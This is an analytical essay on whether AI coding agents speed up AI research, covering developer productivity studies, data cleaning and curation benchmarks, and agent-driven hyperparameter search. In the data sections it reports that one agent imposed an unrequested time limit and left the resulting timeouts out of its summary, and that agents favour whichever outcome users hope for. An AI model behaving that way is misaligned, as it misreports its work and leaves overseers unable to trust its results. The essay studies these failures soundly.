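Developers can work faster with an agent that fails half the time, as long as they notice the failures quickly. To find out whether they do work faster, researchers have to time them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier controlled experiments found developers 21–56% faster with AI on isolated tasks. But METR's 2025 field study, the largest of experienced open-source developers, found that AI slowed them down.

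METR recruited 16 developers who had worked for years on large, well-established projects. They listed 246 real tasks from those projects, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and estimated how long each would take. METR then randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. When they could, most used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and the Claude models of early 2025. The same developers worked on tasks with and without AI, and the two groups of tasks should have been about equally hard because they were assigned randomly.

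Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI. With 16 people the estimate is rough, and a slowdown of only a few percent would also fit the data. But the developers' impression was off by almost 40 percentage points, and in the wrong direction. This is a good reason to discount self-reported speedups, including the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff report.

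The same tools could well have had the opposite effect for someone new to a project or writing a small program from scratch. These developers knew their projects extremely well, so they had little to gain from a tool that could look things up for them. Their projects also had high standards for style and documentation that nobody had fully written down. They spent time reading the AI's output and then rejected more than half of it.

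The tools also improved quickly, and METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with more developers and newer agents. In February 2026 it reported that tasks took about 18% less time with AI for developers who had been in the first trial, and about 4% less for new recruits. Both uncertainty ranges included no effect. METR considered these figures unreliable because the experiment had stopped working as designed.

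The trouble was selection. Some developers didn't want to take part because they would have had to do half of their tasks without AI. Others took part but held back the tasks they least wanted to do by hand, which were presumably the ones where AI helped most. Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI halves the time for four of them and does nothing for the other six. AI saves 20% of the time over all ten. If the developer holds back three of the four tasks that AI speeds up, it saves only 7% on the remaining seven. Randomising the remaining tasks can't correct this, since the missing ones never enter the experiment. Timing tasks had also become harder, because a developer could start an agent on one task and work on another while it ran.

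All of this probably makes the follow-up's estimates too low. METR thought the true speed-up was likely larger, but these data can't show by how much. The refusals also suggest that developers found AI useful, since otherwise they would not have minded working without it. After the first trial, though, we should be careful about treating their enthusiasm as a measure of how much AI speeds them up.

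### A company that set out to double its output

He and colleagues avoided the problem of refusals by studying people who were free to use AI as they liked. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. The researchers obtained records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

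Early adopters of AI were already far more productive than their colleagues before adopting it, so a simple comparison of users with non-users would have been misleading. The study instead used a method economists call difference-in-differences. It compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, then adjusted for the change among colleagues whose use of AI had stayed the same. If a developer goes from 10 pull requests a month to 15 after adopting AI, while those colleagues go from 10 to 11, AI is estimated to have multiplied the developer's output by 1.5/1.1, or about 1.36.

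The company did reach about twice its old output, but it took ten months, and little changed when the announcement came. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they first used AI, kept rising with use, and doubled after roughly nine months. Under the strictest comparison, which looks only at differences between developers within the same calendar month, the gain was 1.5-fold. That comparison removes the effect of anything else that changed across the company, but it may also remove some of the benefit of better tools that reached everyone at once. Developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so He and colleagues don't claim to know the exact size of the effect.

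An engineer under orders to double the number of pull requests can split each piece of work in two. When He and colleagues looked for this, they found instead that pull requests had become larger and that more of them were features and bug fixes. Larger changes aren't clearly a good sign, though, because AI can use more lines than a person would to do the same thing. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. The share of pull requests that the company labelled as AI-authored rose from almost nothing to about 90%, so people's output only doubled even when AI wrote nearly everything.

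The gain was also concentrated in newer projects, with almost none in old ones. This helps reconcile the study with METR's first trial, in which developers used weaker tools on mature projects. Age may not be the only reason for the difference, but old code contains many decisions whose rationale an agent can't find in the files.

This company paid for unlimited use of the tools and encouraged everyone to experiment, so He and colleagues consider their results closer to an upper bound than an industry average.

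### From code to release

Merging a pull request is only one step toward a product that people use. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers who didn't. They counted commits, the individual saved changes that make up a pull request. Autocomplete raised commits by 40%. The cumulative increase was 140% with agents that work alongside the programmer and 180% with agents that work on their own.

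Most of the gain disappears in the later stages of development. The same developers worked on 50% more projects and made 30% more releases, according to a summary by MIT Sloan. LeadDev's *AI isn't making developers more productive* (2026) reports a steeper drop, from 741% more code to 20% more releases. The two sets of figures differ, but in both, the increase in releases is a small fraction of the increase in code.

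Demirer and colleagues attribute the loss to the human steps in the chain. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, a number that measures how easily one input can replace another. At zero, extra AI work would be useless without more human work to go with it, and at very high values either could replace the other. A simplified version of the standard formula shows how restrictive 0.25 is. Let $C$ be the amount of code, $H$ the human effort on everything else and $Y$ the finished output, each equal to 1 before AI. If both inputs have equal weight (an invented assumption), then

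$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}C^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3},$$

where the exponent $-3$ comes from $(0.25 - 1)/0.25$. Raising $C$ to 2.8, which is an increase of 180%, gives $Y = 1.24$. An infinite amount of code would give only 1.26. But if people also put in 20% more effort on the rest, output rises to 1.47. Once code is plentiful, nearly all the remaining gains have to come from the human side.

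The best evidence on that human side is about review. At the company that doubled its output, the number of pull requests per reviewer also doubled. The company kept code moving by having people look at it less closely. Automated review soon covered more of the changes than human review did, and human reviewers became increasingly likely to approve without comment. By April 2026 this hadn't caused visible harm, as developers didn't have to undo or repair merged changes any more often than before. Some damage might take longer to appear, for instance when part of the program suddenly has to change and nobody on the team understands it.

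An agent also may not save time on integration, the work of making a change fit with everything around it. An agent can add a payment option in an afternoon, but someone has to find out whether it breaks the accounting system another team runs. Unclear requirements also slow projects down. With Gwern's Wikipedia pop-up, for instance, faster coding would mostly have produced the wrong versions sooner. That would have had some value, since people often discover they don't want a version by trying it.

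Finally, there may be no demand for the extra software. Across four major app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found a moderate rise in the number of new apps and no rise in total use. People have limited time for apps, so new ones mostly compete with existing ones. Total use is therefore a limited measure of productivity, because better apps could make people happier without increasing it. Counting releases has a similar weakness, because a project that publishes every month may put more into each release. A 30% increase in releases could therefore understate the increase in useful software, although the true figure is probably not as high as 180%.

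### What carries over to research code

A machine-learning experiment script may be a few hundred lines that one person runs for a week and never opens again. Nobody has to maintain it, and its author is usually its only user, so several of the losses between writing code and releasing it matter less. The larger gains in newer projects also suggest that agents should help more with such scripts than with most commercial software. A laboratory doesn't need customers for its experiments, although it does need available computers to run them.

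Laboratories also have long-lived code, such as the main training program and the software that manages thousands of chips. The findings on mature projects are more relevant to this code. TechRadar reports that between August and October 2026, OpenAI's agents succeeded at 43% of tasks that involved building research infrastructure, compared with 58% of analysis tasks.

Programmers' usual ways of finding mistakes carry over least well to research code. When ordinary software goes wrong, it often crashes or a customer complains, but research code can be wrong without anyone noticing. One example is an error in the loss function, the formula that turns a model's errors into the single number that training is meant to reduce. If the formula is wrong, the program still runs, and the number still goes down as expected because training reduces whatever number the formula produces.

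Suppose the team that wants its model to fix bugs across several files trains it on programmers' past fixes. The loss should count only the model's errors in predicting the fix, but an agent writes a script that also counts errors in predicting the bug report. The reports are five times as long as the fixes, so most of the training goes into learning how people write bug reports. The loss still falls smoothly, but the model's score rises by one point instead of four. Unaware of the programming error, the team concludes that this kind of data hardly helps and moves on to something else.

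SWE-bench would have caught a comparable mistake, because somebody had already fixed each bug and written tests for the right behaviour. No such tests exist for a new experiment, because researchers run it to find out what the score will be. The steady rate of repairs at He and colleagues' company also gives little reassurance about such mistakes, because people only repair the mistakes they find.

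Researchers can look for silent errors by training on ten examples to confirm that the model memorises them, or by reproducing an old result before changing anything. The first check would have missed the faulty loss, since the model could memorise reports and fixes together, but the second would probably have exposed it. Agents can run both checks with little effort, and may keep running them when a tired researcher might not, but someone still has to think of a check that would catch the particular error.

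This also affects how useful a time horizon is. METR's scoring program detects which of a model's attempts failed. A researcher who could detect this too could rerun the failed attempts, and an agent that succeeds 80% of the time would be very useful. But if failures go unnoticed and each experiment builds on the one before, the same agent gets five in a row right only about a third of the time.

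## Collecting, cleaning and labelling data

Mistakes in a dataset can be as hard to notice as mistakes in a loss function. Many practitioners think data work matters more than its reputation suggests. Greg Brockman of OpenAI said in February 2023 that inspecting data by hand probably has "the highest value-to-prestige ratio of any activity in machine learning" (reposted in Willison, 2025). If most of the work in a research project is data work, and coding agents help little with it, then faster programming speeds up only the rest of the project.

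### How much time data work takes

People often claim that data scientists, who analyse data and build predictive models, usually for a company, spend 80% of their time preparing data. CrowdFlower's *2016 Data Scientist report* (2016) repeats an older New York Times estimate of up to 80%, and its own chart seemed to confirm it. The chart shows 60% for cleaning and organising data and 19% for collecting data sets, a total of 79%. A Forbes article, which Angela Guess quoted on the website Dataversity, interpreted these figures as shares of working time.

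The percentages were shares of people. The chart's title is "What data scientists spend the most time doing", and CrowdFlower's text explains that three in five respondents spent the most time on cleaning. ADTmag's *Data Scientists Love Jobs, Dislike What They Do Most* (2016) gives the same interpretation. Someone who spends 30% of the week on cleaning and less on each other task would count towards the 60%. The survey therefore doesn't measure how many hours data work takes. It also had only about 80 respondents, and CrowdFlower had a commercial reason to emphasise the problem because it sold data-labelling services.

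For the *2020 State of Data Science* (2020), a survey by Anaconda, which distributes data-science software, 1,099 people divided their working time among six tasks, with percentages that had to add up to 100. They reported spending 19% of it loading data and 26% cleaning it, 45% in total. In Anaconda's *2022 State of Data Science* (2022), 1,966 people reported spending about 38% of their time preparing and cleaning data. The fall may not be real, because the later survey also counted reporting and presentation, which took 16% and left less for everything else. In *Data Science*, a survey by JetBrains, which makes programming tools, nearly half of respondents said they spend at least 30% of their time on data preparation.

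If data work takes 80% of the time and agents don't help with it, Amdahl's law limits the speedup of the whole job to 1.25 times, even if everything else becomes instant. At 45% the limit is 2.2 times, and at 38% it is 2.6 times. The better surveys therefore weaken the objection considerably, although a limit of 2.6 times would still rule out the more dramatic forecasts.

These figures may not apply to an AI laboratory. Anaconda recruited people through social media and its own mailing list, and they estimated their hours from memory. METR's first trial showed that such estimates can be badly wrong. Probably few of the respondents were building large language models. A laboratory can reuse the same cleaned web text for several models, while a company analyst may get a new messy spreadsheet with every question. The calculation also assumes that agents don't help with data at all, which is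 clearly false, since people do much of their data work by writing code.

### The code around the model

Google engineers Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) made a related argument about software in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*. They warned that the quick wins of machine learning produce systems that are expensive to maintain. They suggested that a mature system might contain at most 5% machine-learning code and at least 95% "glue code", which moves data into and out of general-purpose packages. They offered these figures as a possibility and reported no count of any system's code.

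When preparing data, a team adds a new source, then a step to join it to an old one, then a step to take a sample, and each step leaves files that later steps need. Sculley and colleagues call the result a "pipeline jungle". Errors are hard to find in it, and testing it often means running the whole pipeline from end to end.

The 5% figure supports the view that the model is a small part of the job, but it is weak evidence against automation, because the other 95% is also code. Much of that is the sort of connecting code that Trazzi expected language models to speed up. Sculley and colleagues say that scrapping a tangled data pipeline and starting again takes major engineering effort but makes later work much easier. An agent that did the rewriting should greatly reduce that effort.

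Their point about dependencies is stronger. A compiler can usually detect when one piece of code relies on another, but few comparable tools exist for data. In one of their examples, a shop changes its product numbers and keeps both the old and new numbers in its model for a while. The model continues to rely on the old numbers for some products. A year later, somebody deletes the code that fills in the old numbers, and the model's predictions fail. An agent could have made that deletion correctly and passed every test of the code.

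Even correcting an error in the data can make a model work less well. Suppose a thermometer reads two degrees too high, and a model learns from its readings when to turn on the heating. The model has in effect learned to allow for the error, so if somebody repairs the thermometer without retraining the model, the heating comes on at the wrong time.

Interviews suggest that late surprises of this kind are common. Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021), in *"Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work"*, interviewed 53 AI practitioners in India, the United States, and East and West Africa. They found that 92% had experienced at least one "data cascade", in which a problem with the data causes harm further along, often after a long delay. The interviews show that a team can finish a dataset, and even a model, before it discovers that something was wrong. The practitioners worked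 in high-stakes fields such as health, where good data are often scarce, so the figure might be lower at a laboratory that trains on web text. Interviews also can't measure how much work the problems caused.

### What each operation has to get right

Data work consists of several operations, some far easier to check than others. The table lists them in roughly the order a laboratory would carry them out.

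| Operation | What goes in | What comes out | What would count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring | Websites, archives, code projects, paid contributors | Raw files and a record of their origin | The files cover what the model needs to learn, and the laboratory may use them |
| Parsing | Web pages, PDFs, program files | Plain text or tidy records | The text matches what a reader would see, without menus or scrambled tables |
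| Removing duplicates | Documents from many sources | One copy of each | No two remaining documents are the same for the purpose at hand |
| Filtering | Documents and a rule or score | A smaller collection | A model trained on the smaller collection does better |
| Labelling | Examples and instructions | Examples with answers or ratings | The labels are true, or match what the laboratory wants |
| Mixing sources | Several finished collections | The proportions of each to use in training | The trained model does better on everything that matters |
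| Building training environments | Tasks, software to run them in, a scoring program | Tasks that a model can attempt for a score | Good solutions score well and bad ones don't |

Parsing is the closest to ordinary programming. A person can compare a web page with the extracted text to see whether a paragraph is missing, and an agent can turn such cases into tests. Removing exact duplicates is also simple. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), laboratories remove duplicates both by web address and by document as part of the standard training pipeline.

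Removing near-duplicates requires deciding how similar two examples must be to count as the same, and the program that finds duplicates can't make that decision. For example, if a team is training a model to repair bugs that span several files, two copies of the same project may contain the same fix with different variable names. Having both copies in the training data wastes a little computing time, but if one is in the training data and the other is in the test, the model has been trained on the answer. The team therefore needs a looser definition of "the same" when it compares training data with test data than when it removes duplicates within the training data.

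Someone has to train a model to find out whether a mixture of training data is right. *Agentic Large Language Models* gives the example of SmolLM3, whose developers trained it on 11.2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in three stages, with a changing mix of web text, mathematics and code. A program can confirm that the data contain the intended share of mathematics, but not that this share was the right one.

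The order of the cleaning steps also matters. For example, if a recipe cuts every page to its first thousand words before removing menus, a page with a long menu loses most of its article. *CDR-Bench* (2026) tests whether language models faithfully carry out cleaning recipes in which the order matters.

A training environment is harder to get right than a fixed dataset, because a model will search for ways to score well on it. A flaw in the scorer can reward the same trick thousands of times, whereas a mislabelled example teaches one wrong answer. The Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at only 29% of tasks that involved building training and evaluation environments, and this difficulty may be part of the reason.

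### Why cleaning is hard to hand over

Whether something is an error depends on what the data are for. Code that fails its tests is probably noise in a dataset for teaching a model to write good programs, but it is the most valuable part of a dataset for bug repair. Similarly, correcting the spelling in customers' messages makes them easier to search, but a chatbot trained on the corrected messages gets no practice with misspelled ones. An agent asked to "clean this dataset" can't tell from the files alone whether it should make such changes.

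Common tests of data cleaning avoid this difficulty by settling the answer in advance. *Cleaning or Recalling?* (2026) lists how the errors in several of these tests arise. One table of US hospitals has 509 faulty cells, each with one character replaced by an "x". Another table combines film data from IMDb and Rotten Tomatoes, and some of its 1,965 "errors" are simply the value from the other site. If one site gives a film's length as 118 minutes and the other gives 120, the test counts one of them as wrong, but a person may have no way to tell which is right.

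The hospital errors are easier to fix than many real errors, because a model that knows US place names can restore the missing letter. Most real gaps can't be filled correctly from the rest of the dataset. If a bug report omits the software version, an agent can guess the most common one, but only the person who wrote the report may know which it was. People who use the table later can't tell such a guess from a real value. *Can LLMs Clean Up Your Mess?* (2026), a survey of data preparation with language models, warns that cleaning agents lack good safeguards against these invented repairs and errors that build up from one step to the next.

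A filter that removes the wrong documents produces no error message. The program finishes normally and leaves a smaller file, as expected. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes automated filters that flag and remove legitimate text in African American English. Nobody would notice the problem by reading the remaining text. Someone would need a reason to check the rejected documents, and would have to read a sample of them.

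Coding agents may be especially prone to miss such mistakes. Braun, in *Coding Agents doing Science... not well*, describes using one for data analysis at a company. The agent wrote the code well but was too quick to accept good results. It treated a very low error rate as a success even though the category had only five examples. It put a 30-second limit on a simulation without being asked, then didn't mention in its summary that 9 of the 20 cases had timed out. When 5% of the rows had missing values, it attributed this to bad data, although Braun had repeatedly explained that the dataset was among the company's most carefully maintained and that a gap probably meant they had misunderstood it.

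Braun thinks this is because these systems learned to write software, where the absence of error messages usually means success. This is one person's experience and a guess about its cause. Braun found a partial remedy in adding a second agent with instructions to look for other explanations of each result. Its objections were good, but somebody still had to watch the first agent or call in the second.

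### Setting a filter's threshold

Filtering is a good example of the difficulty because the code is trivial. A model scores each document, and one line of code keeps those above a threshold. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (Kang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of several scores and thresholds on the same collection.

The collection comes from a benchmark called DataComp and consists of images and their captions. The aim is to choose the image-caption pairs that best train a small CLIP model, which learns to match images with text. The training program stays the same, so any difference in the result comes from the choice of data and some random variation. The result is the trained model's average score on 38 tasks.

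One method uses a larger CLIP model that somebody has already trained. This model rates how well each caption fits its image, and the filter keeps the top 30%. Another method, DSIR, favours examples whose wording resembles that of the target tasks. D4 looks for examples that are very similar to each other and thins them out. All of these sound reasonable. Training on everything gave a score of 0.134, and the filters gave the following:

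| Method | 70% kept | 50% kept | 30% kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSIR | 0.125 | 0.123 | 0.108 |
| D4 | 0.131 | 0.125 | 0.109 |
| Random choice | – | 0.125 | – |
| Match between caption and image | – | – | 0.147 |

Keeping 30% of the pairs was the best choice with one score and the worst with the other two. At 50%, DSIR and D4 did no better than random selection. Someone who read a few hundred of the remaining pairs might well have approved of all these filters, but the only way to rank them was to train models on the pairs each one kept.

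The answer also applies only to this setting. Kang and colleagues point out that no selection technique works everywhere. A strict threshold may suit a short training run, but a much longer run would repeat the same few good examples so often that adding some fresh but worse ones would help more. A laboratory that sets its threshold with small trial runs therefore assumes that the best threshold for a small model is also good for a large one.

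### What models already do

Kang and colleagues cite automated methods for discarding unhelpful examples, removing duplicates, adjusting data mixtures, rewriting text and generating new examples. According to them, people still make most of the decisions about which technique to use, how to adapt it and when to change it after a disappointing result.

Labelling has probably changed the most. In *DCA-Bench*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2024) used language models to judge whether written answers had correctly identified a fault in a dataset, then compared 92 of the judgements with their own. GPT-4o agreed with the researchers 98% of the time. The older GPT-3.5 agreed 68% of the time, and more than half of the answers it accepted were wrong. Both models produced confident labels in the right format, so the researchers needed human labels for the same answers to see which model was more reliable.

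Human labels aren't a perfect standard, though. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) looked for mistakes in ten widely used test sets. Software flagged examples for which a trained model confidently predicted a different label, and paid reviewers checked them. The paper estimated that at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong on average, and at least 6% in the validation set of ImageNet, a well-known photograph dataset. This weakens the argument that people must do the labelling because they are reliable. But the reviewers confirmed only about half of the flagged errors, so automatically changing every flagged label would have introduced about as many errors as it removed.

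*Cleaning or Recalling?* cites earlier work in which a general language model, given a few examples, could do as well as specialised systems at finding errors, filling gaps and matching records in tables, at least on the tasks studied. *Can LLMs Clean Up Your Mess?* adds that large tables are still difficult because a model can't read them all at once, and that agents that process them in steps are often slow and expensive. Cheaper models should reduce both problems, but not the difficulty of deciding what counts as an error.

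### Finding faults that nobody has pointed out

SWE-bench gives a model a bug report. Faults in a dataset often come with no report, so the agent has to notice them itself. Huang and colleagues built DCA-Bench to test this. They collected 221 problems that users or maintainers had reported on eight dataset-sharing platforms, and restored the files to their state before the fixes. In one case, the description lists 194 short stories, 100 with the answer "yes" and 94 with "no", but the data file contains 190, with 99 and 91.

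Each model tried every case with four levels of help. It got only the files at the first level, a general description of the problem at the second, also the names of the files involved at the third, and some of the details at the fourth. Without a hint, the best model, DeepSeek-R1, found 30% of the problems. With the most detailed hint and access to reference material on data curation, it found 78%. GPT-4o went from 20% to 76%. The models could therefore recognise most of these problems when given hints, but usually missed them without hints.

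The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and most read the files without running code, so a current agent would probably score far above 30%. It would surely count the stories. The scoring was also somewhat harsh, because Huang and colleagues can't guarantee that they labelled every fault, and a model got no credit for finding a real problem they hadn't listed. But I expect the gap between finding a fault unaided and recognising it from a hint to shrink more slowly than the scores rise, because a file can be wrong in indefinitely many ways and a hint rules out nearly all of them.

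*KRAMABENCH* (Lai, Vitagliano and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI systems can build whole data pipelines. Lai and colleagues wrote and solved 104 problems that draw on 1,700 files from 24 sources in six fields, including astronomy, law and archaeology. A system has to find the relevant files, clean and combine them, and calculate the answer. The best system got 55% right. When Lai and colleagues supplied exactly the right files, accuracy rose only to 62%, so most failures happened after the search. Leading models identified at most 42% of the important steps and fully implemented only 20% of the individual tasks.

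Results on tidy data can be misleading. An agent in *An Agentic Approach to Metadata Reasoning* (2026) chose tables from small, clean databases with an average score of 95.8%, on a measure that penalises both missed tables and wrongly chosen ones. The paper concludes that such databases don't test the difficult part, which is finding the right table among many similar ones of varying quality. KramaBench's astronomy problems, by contrast, have about 1,500 tables to choose from.

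Most of these tests also use data that stay the same. In practice, records arrive late, arrive twice or change after they arrive. For example, a program that counts new bug reports every night might pass every earlier test, but if the server is down on Monday and delivers Monday's reports on Tuesday, the program might add them to Tuesday's total or leave them out. *ArrivalBench* (2026) studies agent-built pipelines under these conditions and finds, in the words of its subtitle, that they are "correct once and wrong under time". This is another case of Sculley's maintenance problem, which a high score on a fixed set of files does little to rule out.

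Josh Wills, who builds pipelines for pre-training data at Datology AI, explains in Heavybit's *Ep. #13, Building Trillion-Scale Data Pipelines with Josh Wills* that he likes using agents to set up and run his benchmarks but doesn't trust them to interpret the results. He says some relevant fact is always outside what the agent can read, and the agent doesn't detect that it is missing. He also avoids telling the agent which project he hopes will win, because it then finds a way to favour that project. The interviewer, CL Kao, said agents had improved. Six months earlier, they would often write the code for a benchmark and stop without running it, but now they worked towards getting results.

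### Agents that choose the training data

The most direct evidence comes from giving an agent the entire cycle of choosing data, training a model on them and revising the choice. Kang and colleagues built a benchmark for this called CURATION-BENCH. In its main task, the agent may pick 10,000 examples from a pool of 665,000 to train a model that can already answer questions about images. A fixed program trains the model on the chosen examples and scores it on eight benchmarks, and the agent has ten attempts to improve its choice. An automatic check rejects any selection that contains the test questions.

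Without extra training, the model scores 28.8. Training on the full pool raises this to 37.1, and a random 10,000 gives 31.9 on average. The results with an ordinary prompt were:

| Who chose the 10,000 examples | Average score |
|---|---|
| Random, best of ten tries | 32.5 |
| ICONS (published method) | 33.3 |
| LESS (published method) | 33.6 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 33.7 |
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 33.3 |
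| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 32.8 |

The best agents therefore matched methods that specialists had designed. On the DataComp task from the filtering example, Claude Code scored 0.166, well above the 0.147 of the best published filter. The agents' own errors crashed fewer than ten of more than 500 rounds.

The gain on the main task is less impressive once the computing power used by trial runs is counted. Ten rounds of 10,000 examples take about as much training as one run on 100,000, and Kang and colleagues found that 100,000 random examples also gave 33.7. A laboratory that had the whole pool and wanted to train one model could have skipped the search. Careful selection is more useful when examples are scarce or when many later models will use the same set.

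The agents' searches were also narrow. After the second round of one session, Claude changed only how many examples came from each source. Kang and colleagues had a language model label each round, and it classed only 27% of Claude's rounds as a new kind of approach and 47% as superficial changes. Giving Claude a list of other strategies made it try new ones more often, but its best score didn't improve. Claude tended to describe more ambitious ideas in its notes and then carry out the easiest version.

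Claude did better under a stricter instruction to choose a published method in every round and adapt it into working code. It tried a new kind of approach in 67% of rounds, and its best selection scored 34.9, beating both published methods that Kang and colleagues ran with 100,000 examples. The winning rule combined two criteria in a way no person had designed. It kept examples on which the model made large errors, because a model learns little from what it already gets right, but dropped those with the very largest errors, which were probably garbled.

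That result is tentative because each condition had only three sessions, and under the strict instruction the best score in each session ranged from 32.6 to 34.9. Another strict instruction, to justify each change with evidence from earlier runs, made Claude's reasoning look much better but lowered its average score to 32.9, so well-argued notes are not a reliable sign of good data decisions. A person also had to realise that the agent needed to be pushed towards published methods, although anyone can now reuse that instruction.

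Agents could improve examples as well as select them. In another experiment, Claude looked at the model's mistakes, picked examples related to them and had a second language model rewrite those examples. With Qwen3.5-9B as the second model, 10,000 rewritten examples gave a score of 34.1 after ten rounds and 34.7 after twenty. Rewriting with a fixed template gave 32.6, and only 33.8 even with 100,000 examples. But when Claude used another small model, Gemma3-4B, the score after ten rounds was only 32.8. The value of the synthetic data depended heavily on which model wrote it, and again the only way to find this out was to train on the results.

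In all of these experiments, the agent received scores on the same benchmarks used to judge its final result, so part of the gain may come from fitting those benchmarks. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026) tries to limit this by having agents improve a model in several domains at once and then testing the model on separate benchmarks. It is one of several new tests in which agents control the data. In another, PostTrainBench, they also choose the training method.

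The agents also got a score after every attempt, feedback that data workers often lack. When Kang and colleagues allowed 50 rounds instead of ten, the average result was still rising at the end. That is encouraging for post-training, where a laboratory can do many small runs. It can do very few full-size runs to test the main pre-training mixture, so it has to rely on small trials and on people's judgement of what good data look like. According to the same Russian-language article, OpenAI's researchers still consider themselves better at judging this than their agents.

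## Improving a training program against a fixed score

A team that has finished its dataset can still get a better model from it by improving the training program. Agents should find this easier than cleaning data, because every run ends with a score. If the team has decided which score matters, an agent can try one change after another without asking anyone whether the last one helped. People automated part of this work long before language models could write code.

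### Searching for good settings

A training program has settings called hyperparameters, which people choose before training starts. The learning rate, for instance, determines how much the program changes the model's numbers at each step. If it's too low, the model learns slowly, and if it's too high, the changes overshoot and the model may get worse. Other hyperparameters set how many layers the model has or how many examples it processes at once. The best value of one often depends on the others, so a team can't simply tune them one at a time.

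The simplest automatic method is random search, which tries random combinations and keeps the best. Better methods use the results of earlier runs. One of them, TPE, divides those runs into good and bad ones, then tries values that are common among the good runs and rare among the bad ones. Another, CMA-ES, draws each new combination $x$ from a bell-shaped distribution,

$$x \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu, \sigma^2 C),$$

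where $\mu$ is the current best guess, $\sigma$ is how far to stray from it, and the matrix $C$ records which settings should go up or down together. As results come in, CMA-ES shifts $\mu$ towards the combinations that scored best and adjusts $\sigma$ and $C$. Neither method has any idea what a learning rate is.

Researchers have also used automatic search to find new model layouts and, occasionally, new learning rules. *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) mentions AutoML-Zero, which evolved learning algorithms from basic mathematical operations, and a search through symbolic programs that discovered Lion, a rule for updating a model's parameters. But each of these searches covered a compact set of possibilities and relied on short trial tasks.

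A coding agent can change any line of the program, so nobody has to list the possible changes in advance. It can add a term to the loss function or repair a bug as easily as it can lower the learning rate. It also starts with some information about what usually works, learned from the papers and code in its training data.

### Karpathy's autoresearch

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding employees, described an experiment in which an agent spent two days improving the training of a small language model. The whole program had only 630 lines, according to Kahn (2026), in *‘The Karpathy Loop’*, an article in Fortune. Karpathy called the system autoresearch. freeCodeCamp, a website that teaches programming, describes how it works:

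1. The agent edits the training code to try out an idea.
2. The program trains a model for five minutes.
3. The program measures the validation loss, which is how badly the model predicts text that it didn't see in training.
4. If the loss has fallen, the agent keeps the change and builds on it. If not, it restores the previous version.
5. The agent writes the outcome to a results file and goes back to step 1.

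This allows about a hundred experiments a night. The agent may edit only the file with the training code, not the code that loads the data or measures the loss. Otherwise, it could lower the loss by testing the model on easier text. The program reports the loss in bits per byte, and lower scores are better. A model that gave every correct next byte a probability of one half would score 1.

In two days the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that helped. The many failures hardly mattered because each took only five minutes. Karpathy then applied the 20 changes to a model with twice as many layers. They cut the time needed to train it to the level of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. This is a respectable gain because Karpathy thought he had already tuned the code fairly well by hand.

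Some of the changes were better values for ordinary settings, while others corrected the program itself. According to the newsletter article *The Dawn of Autonomous ML*, the agent found that the model's attention was too diffuse because a multiplier was missing. The attention mechanism gives each earlier word a score and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. Without a multiplier, two words with scores of 0.9 and 0.1 get weights of 69% and 31%, so the less relevant word still counts for a lot. If the program first multiplies the scores by 5, the weights become 98% and 2%. TPE could have found a good value for this multiplier only if somebody had realised that the program needed one.

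Critics replied that Karpathy had mostly rediscovered AutoML, the established field of automatic search for model settings and network layouts. He called the older layout search "totally useless by comparison", because his agent could write arbitrary code, learn from its previous experiments and look things up online.

Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, tested this claim on Karpathy's own program. They gave each of nine search methods 24 hours of training time on one graphics chip, and repeated every search three times. The older methods could adjust only 14 hyperparameters, within ranges that people had set. Every search started from a loss of about 0.991. These were some of the results:

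| Method | What it could change | Best loss (average of three searches) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent with Qwen3.5-27B | 14 settings | 0.9904 |
| Random search | 14 settings | 0.9873 |
| Agent with Qwen3.5-27B | The whole program | 0.9814 |
| CMA-ES | 14 settings | 0.9785 |
| Agent with Claude Opus 4.6 | The whole program | 0.9770 |
| TPE | 14 settings | 0.9768 |
| CMA-ES combined with Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 settings | 0.9739 |

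TPE and the agent with Opus 4.6 effectively tied, since the gap between them is about a tenth of the variation between repeated searches. The freedom to rewrite the program gave that agent no measurable advantage over TPE, a 2011 method that uses no knowledge of language models. The agent with the smaller Qwen model did worse than random search when restricted to the 14 settings. It made tiny changes and stayed close to its starting point.

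The best result came from a hybrid of CMA-ES and a language model. CMA-ES made a proposal for every trial, but in 30% of the trials the language model was given CMA-ES's internal figures and the recent results and could replace the proposal with its own, which it nearly always did. CMA-ES keeps exact track of hundreds of past runs, which the smaller language models did badly, while the language model contributes knowledge of how such training programs usually behave. Even with a very small language model, the hybrid did slightly better than TPE.

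The critics had a point, at least about this program, because older methods could reach the same loss as the agent. But those methods only work after someone has decided which settings to vary and within what ranges, and an agent can make those decisions itself. An agent can also run TPE as one of its tools. The comparison dates from March 2026, and stronger models have appeared since.

### People and agents with the same amount of time

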